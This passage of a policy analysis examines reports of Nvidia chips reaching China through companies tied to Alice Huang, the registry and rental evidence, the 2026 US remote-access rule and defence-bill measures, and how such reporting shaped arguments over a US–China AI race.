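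The largest entries appear to be for remote access. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million a unit, which suggests that each unit was a complete rack of 72 chips, for a total of around 76,000 chips. The entries amended a contract that let Apex use chips in data centres abroad until 2028. If the companies kept to that contract, none of those chips went to China.

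### Evidence from inside China

The most direct evidence of restricted chips in China came from Bloomberg. Its report, published in Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), describes two Chinese companies installing Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Neither a licensed sale nor renting abroad can explain a Blackwell rack in Shanghai. But one rack is little evidence of the scale of the trade, and the data centre's link to Huang does not show that she or Megaspeed supplied the rack.

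Reuters found a larger quantity of equipment in a Chinese central bank registry of assets that companies use to secure loans and leases. The records list up to 764 servers and modules. Of these, 512 are servers leased by Century Litong, a Shanghai company that corporate records connect to Alice Huang's relatives. Most of the leases list the Shanghai data centre as the location. The other 252 are modules that a related company pledged as collateral for a $70 million loan, and their location is undisclosed.

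Reuters cautioned that the registry does not prove the servers held banned chips. However, one entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", or just under one petaflop (a million billion operations a second) per chip. This is very close to the speed Nvidia advertises for the H100 and H800, and more than six times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia could still sell to China when Century Litong arranged its leases in 2024. These servers therefore probably held chips that needed a licence by 2024, although a buyer could have imported H800s legally before October 2023.

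Even if each of the 764 units held eight restricted chips, the total would be about 6,100, or 2.5% of the reported 240,000. The registry also lists more than 10,000 Nvidia networking cards at the Shanghai site. Nvidia's usual server design has one such card per chip, so the site may have held more servers than the registry lists, but their chips would still be only a small part of the 240,000. Stanciuc mentions that the New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang, and some of these may be the same machines. This evidence makes it likely that companies tied to her had restricted chips in China, but it is far from enough to confirm the figure of 240,000.

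A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company had never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries, and had never owned or run the Shanghai data centre. This denial leaves part of The Information's account open, because it does not rule out business with Century Litong, a separate company. However, the registry does not show that Tencent bought, rented or operated any of the servers in it.

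### Nvidia's introductions and the investment in DeepSeek

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported the origins of the Alibaba business in The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*. Three people with direct knowledge told them that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, months before the controls took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports two introductions in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs*. Two of the three sources said the introductions helped Huang, who was new to the business, win Alibaba as a customer and then borrow from banks to buy Nvidia chips. One said Nvidia had introduced Alibaba to other companies for the same purpose, but the reporters could not learn which.

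According to this account, the aim was to let Alibaba use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. No US rule prohibited that in 2022, so the word "workaround" in the headline may be misleading. Nvidia's staff may have expected the controls and prepared a way around them, or they may have been doing ordinary sales work for a large customer that wanted capacity abroad. Because Nvidia introduced the two sides, it is harder to argue that the company merely failed to notice the later business, but the introductions are not evidence that it helped anyone smuggle chips.

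Osawa and Liu open by calling Alice Huang "the alleged Chinese spy involved in smuggling Nvidia chips into China". The word "alleged" qualifies the spying but not the smuggling, which US authorities were still investigating. The spying allegation came from the New York Times, which reported in October 2026 that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Information repeated the allegation with the word "reportedly", and Reuters could not verify it.

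Beijing denies the allegation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe that Alice Huang obtained trade secrets. A Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policy is to comply with the controls and that the company is cooperating with congressional investigations. Jensen Huang resigned over the reports in November and returned to his post 11 days later.

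The Information also reported that Alice Huang's network had "recently invested" in DeepSeek, citing three people with direct knowledge. The article, *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*, had appeared by 12 November, and its public page carried no correction notice that day.

DeepSeek had just raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and registration records updated in November allow a partial check. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names ten investors from those records, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile. Reuters did not tie any of the ten to Alice Huang. But Yicai gives the names only as examples, and her associates could have invested through one of the funds. The claim about promised chips is harder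 to check, because a company register would not record such a promise. DeepSeek would plausibly have welcomed one, since it was still waiting for Huawei's training chips.

### The rules tighten

In August 2026, two months before the spying allegation became public, The Information reported that the US government was already preparing a rule on remote access. The scandal therefore did not prompt the rule, though it may have sped it up. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), published on 12 November, describes how Chinese companies tried to secure capacity ahead of the rule. Three people told Reuters that some companies had contacted data centre operators abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so.

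The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on remote access to GPUs on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Reuters reports that the new rules also tighten exports of such chips to several Southeast Asian countries. On 23 November, the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist, citing concern that they might divert equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes this and says Apex has never diverted chips in breach of US rules.

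The Information reported in November that officials were under pressure to approve H200 sales. Such sales would expand Chinese developers' access to Nvidia chips, while the remote-access rule would restrict it. But the H200 is not equivalent to what developers could use in data centres abroad, because it is a Hopper chip and those data centres could offer the newer Blackwells.

The Information wrote of a "dire future" for Chinese developers as they lose access to both chips and American models. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely. A gap of a year would be a serious handicap in such a fast-moving field, but the estimate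 assumes that Washington grants no licences and that Moonshot finds no substitute. Moonshot's overseas access may also provide an innocent explanation for the Blackwell fingerprint that Unemployment Labs found in Kimi K3, because the company could have trained the model on rented chips while that was still legal.

Losing access to American models would mainly affect distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, and in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters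 that it was only one of several factors. Neither view is a reliable guide to how much a crackdown would slow the developers, because the official had a policy to defend and the developers had reputations to protect.

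## How the reports entered arguments about a US–China AI race

People have used reports about DeepSeek and smuggled chips to argue for tighter export controls, for looser ones, and against treating AI as a race. Those who accept the race narrative believe that the US and China are competing for a decisive lead in AI, and that governments should judge policy by its effect on that lead.

### Amodei's argument for keeping a lead

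In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made US chip export controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with DeepSeek.

His argument starts from the premise that more computation in training produces better models. When a new idea makes training cheaper, companies spend the savings on training a smarter model, so demand for chips doesn't fall. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips, and if China did not, the US and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI systems can help build better ones. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

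V3's low cost did not trouble him. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he rated V3 about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. A training cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been normal. If he was right, the alarm in Meta's war rooms is poor evidence that the controls had failed, because Meta's engineers could have been shocked by an on-trend cost if their own work was behind the trend.

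Supporters of the controls often add that a lead would give the US time to make AI safe. Amodei left this argument out of his January essay, which is about keeping democracies ahead and denying China military dominance. He made it in April of the same year in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he suggested the US could "spend" part of its lead on learning how its models work before building much more powerful ones. The Information's reporting has no bearing on whether companies would do that. A lead over China makes it easier for an American company to slow down, but the company would still be competing with other American companies.

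Of the reports, those describing chip shortages best support Amodei's argument. If Chinese companies lacked the servers to run R2, and if Moonshot's releases would slow down without rented chips, then the controls are holding Chinese AI back in some way. Concluding that the US will have a lasting lead also requires assuming that the country with the most chips will have the best AI.

Amodei expected some smuggling. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He wrote that smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion.

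The Information's November 2026 report somewhat weakens this argument. The $7.5 billion it reports is not far below the amount he thought hard to hide, although it covers about three years and may include rented chips that never entered China. The reported 240,000 chips are far more than the "few tens of thousands" that he said the controls were never designed to stop, but far fewer than the millions he considered decisive.

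### Smuggling and the case for enforcement

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats smuggling as a much bigger problem. In its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies abroad, buy chips in bulk and divert some of them. Grunewald and Fist ran the model many times, using a range of values for uncertain inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

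The clearest documented use of The Information's reporting in a policy argument is in a paper that cites Qianer Liu's August 2024 article "Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry". The paper cites the article for a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s, and for sellers' tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. It also uses her article and New York Times reporting to calculate that three smuggling cases probably earned about $140 million in profit. The US government's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million.

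The CNAS estimate depends partly on press reports, because Grunewald and Fist based the model's inputs on known cases where they could. If reporters mostly hear about the largest orders, the model will overstate the trade. As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with a total implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and two sellers could advertise the same chips. Members of Congress have since repeated the CNAS range in a letter about Nvidia's chips, without explaining where it came from.

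The Blackwell report of December 2025 can be used to argue for or against the export controls. Thousands of banned chips apparently reached DeepSeek, so the controls failed to keep them out. But the former White House official Saif Khan argued that the smuggling also showed how badly China lacked chips of its own, so the controls were denying it something it needed. Both readings can be true, and whether the controls are worth having depends on how much gets through. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Smuggling at 1% would hardly matter, while 40% would undo much of the policy. A report about several thousand chips at one company can't narrow that range much.

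The House Select Committee on China has relied on both readings. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in December 2025 to question the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200. In a press release about the letter, the committee attributed the weakness of Chinese chip production to American export controls. In the letter, Moolenaar (2025) warned against giving China potentially millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own, and cited Bloomberg's summary of the Blackwell report in a footnote. His position is consistent, because controls that leak can still hold China back, and anyone who believes this has good reason to want better enforcement.

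### Nvidia's argument against the controls

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help the Chinese chipmakers they are meant to slow down. At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang called them a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia assumes that customers who can't buy its chips will invest in Huawei's instead, and that it will lose money it could have spent on research.

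*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also makes the point about research money. It adds that controls on chipmaking machines are more likely to work than controls on chips, because the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install, while chips are small, easy to hide and made by the millions.

The Huawei reports are the best evidence for Nvidia's argument. DeepSeek had V4 running on Huawei's Ascend chips on the day the model was released, and has reportedly helped Huawei design future chips. It would have had less reason to do either if it could have bought Blackwells freely. But the controls are only part of the explanation. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, and it was slow to let in H200s even after Trump had allowed their sale. Nvidia could reply that Beijing learned from the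 controls not to depend on American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, lifting the controls would probably not bring all the customers back.

The reports offer less support for the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American developers, too small a gap to have been the main cause of its innovations. But DeepSeek's engineers did respond to the controls by putting a lot of work into hiding the delays caused by the H800's deliberately slow links.

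### The argument against a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, rejects the race narrative itself. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the story of two countries racing for a decisive strategic advantage distorts reality and could bring about the race it describes, since a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too.

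Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* blames the technology industry for doing much to spread the idea of a US–China AI race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of Meta's AI work, is one of the article's main figures.

The report on Meta's war rooms fits this account, since many readers turned one company's fear of its competitors into a story about two countries. Beijing's delay over the H200 is also evidence against an all-out race, because a government set on winning one would presumably have let its companies buy the best chips on offer. Smuggled Blackwells show that Chinese developers badly want to compete, as companies everywhere do. The Information's sources mostly knew about companies, so their accounts are poor evidence of what China's leaders intend.

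An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the race metaphor because AI competition has no finish line and others quickly copy or distil whatever the leader learns. The American accusations of distillation against six Chinese companies fit this description. A supporter of export controls could accept all of this and answer that it makes chips more important, because methods are much easier to copy than Blackwell chips.

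*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, forecasts the race in detail. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes its two endings, a "Slowdown" in which safety rules lead to enormously beneficial AI and a "Race" in which AI comes to dominate the galaxy. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, using smuggled chips, older chips it can buy, and domestic chips about three years behind the best.

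This list of where Chinese companies get their chips has held up well. Its main omission is chips rented abroad, which Megaspeed's records suggest were a large source for Alibaba. The 12% figure can't be checked against The Information's reports, because they cover only some companies and purchases. The scenario also had Beijing start pooling Chinese companies' research in mid-2026, but in the reports from that year, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba were still finding chips separately.

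It is unclear whether the scenario's assumption about smuggling came from The Information. By 2025, CNAS had counted six news outlets with evidence of large-scale smuggling, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors could have learned about it from any of them. Amodei's essay took its chip count from SemiAnalysis rather than The Information.

### What Congress cited, and the problem of interested sources

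Senators' letters to Lutnick relied on outlets other than The Information. On 3 February 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website. They cited Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and an earlier CNAS paper on chips. Much of their complaint was that Washington had left the H800 legal to export to China until October 2023, a fault in the rules that DeepSeek's own technical report was enough to reveal.

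Seven Democratic senators objected to H200 sales in a letter on 12 December 2025, two days after the Blackwell report. The letter, also from the Senate Banking Committee, cites the New York Times and the Financial Times on smuggling. The Information may have influenced what these senators and their staff believed, but the letters contain no evidence of it.

Anonymous sources are a weak basis for policy because they may want a particular policy. Someone who favours tighter controls has a reason to tell reporters about smuggling, and someone who favours looser ones has a reason to exaggerate Huawei's progress. The Blackwell report came out two days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, when opponents of that decision had a strong motive to talk. The timing may be a coincidence, and people with a motive can still tell the truth. Named speakers have interests too, since Amodei's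 company competes with DeepSeek and Huang's sells chips. In March 2026 Warren and the Republican Jim Banks wrote that officials should stop relying on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome".

Their letter, from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites stronger evidence. Federal prosecutors had just charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send about $510 million of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Some of the servers allegedly contained B200s. The charges are unproven and do not concern DeepSeek, but they make the route described in the Blackwell report look much less "far-fetched" than Nvidia had suggested. The House Select Committee on China obtained Nvidia's own records of helping DeepSeek with R1, which are harder to dispute than an insider's memory.

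Competing outlets can also check one another, as Reuters did when it searched Chinese loan records for Nvidia servers. This works less well when both outlets rely on the same sources. Technical evidence avoids that problem, but the Blackwell fingerprint identifies only the type of chip, not how it reached China. A source with a motive to mislead reporters is therefore most likely to succeed when describing how chips crossed the border, the detail that matters most to people who want better enforcement.

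### The defence bill and talks with Beijing

By late 2026 the dispute had moved to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, sets out what they would do:

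| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and gives allies 150 days to align their own rules |

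Grunewald and Fist recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China, and the Chip Security Act comes closest to that. The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, since Washington already refuses to license them, but it would stop a president from changing that policy. The MATCH Act would make it harder for Huawei to fill the gap Nvidia leaves.

Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reported that new controls "may be back on the table" and that White House officials had sent comments on them to congressional staff in late October. Lawmakers were adding the measures in July, months before the spying allegation became public, so the scandal over Alice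 Huang, which the headline links to the push, can't have started it. The scandal probably did make the measures harder to remove. Opponents kept trying, including former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, who called for a bill without the chip rules in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

On 30 November Nvidia announced an expanded compliance programme that will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to run software that can track its chips (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Three days later Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three measures. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last they needed to go into the bill.

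Scott then opened a hearing at which Jensen Huang told him that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In May 2025, Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. His admission confirms that the trade exists, but not that DeepSeek's Blackwells were part of it or that 240,000 chips entered China. Huang maintained that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and said Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes in its data centres.

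Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and asked why he now supported it. If Nvidia has changed its mind, the scandal is a more likely reason than any news about Huawei. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers would still have to pass it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.

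The two governments were meanwhile discussing how to make AI safer. They had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Voice of America, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in writing.

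These talks don't fit easily into a strict race narrative, in which anything that helps the rival is a loss. But they are weak evidence of restraint, because neither country has promised to build less or give anything up. The US issued its rule on remote access in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. A channel for reporting AI accidents doesn't give China any chips, so the US can want both the channel and tighter controls.
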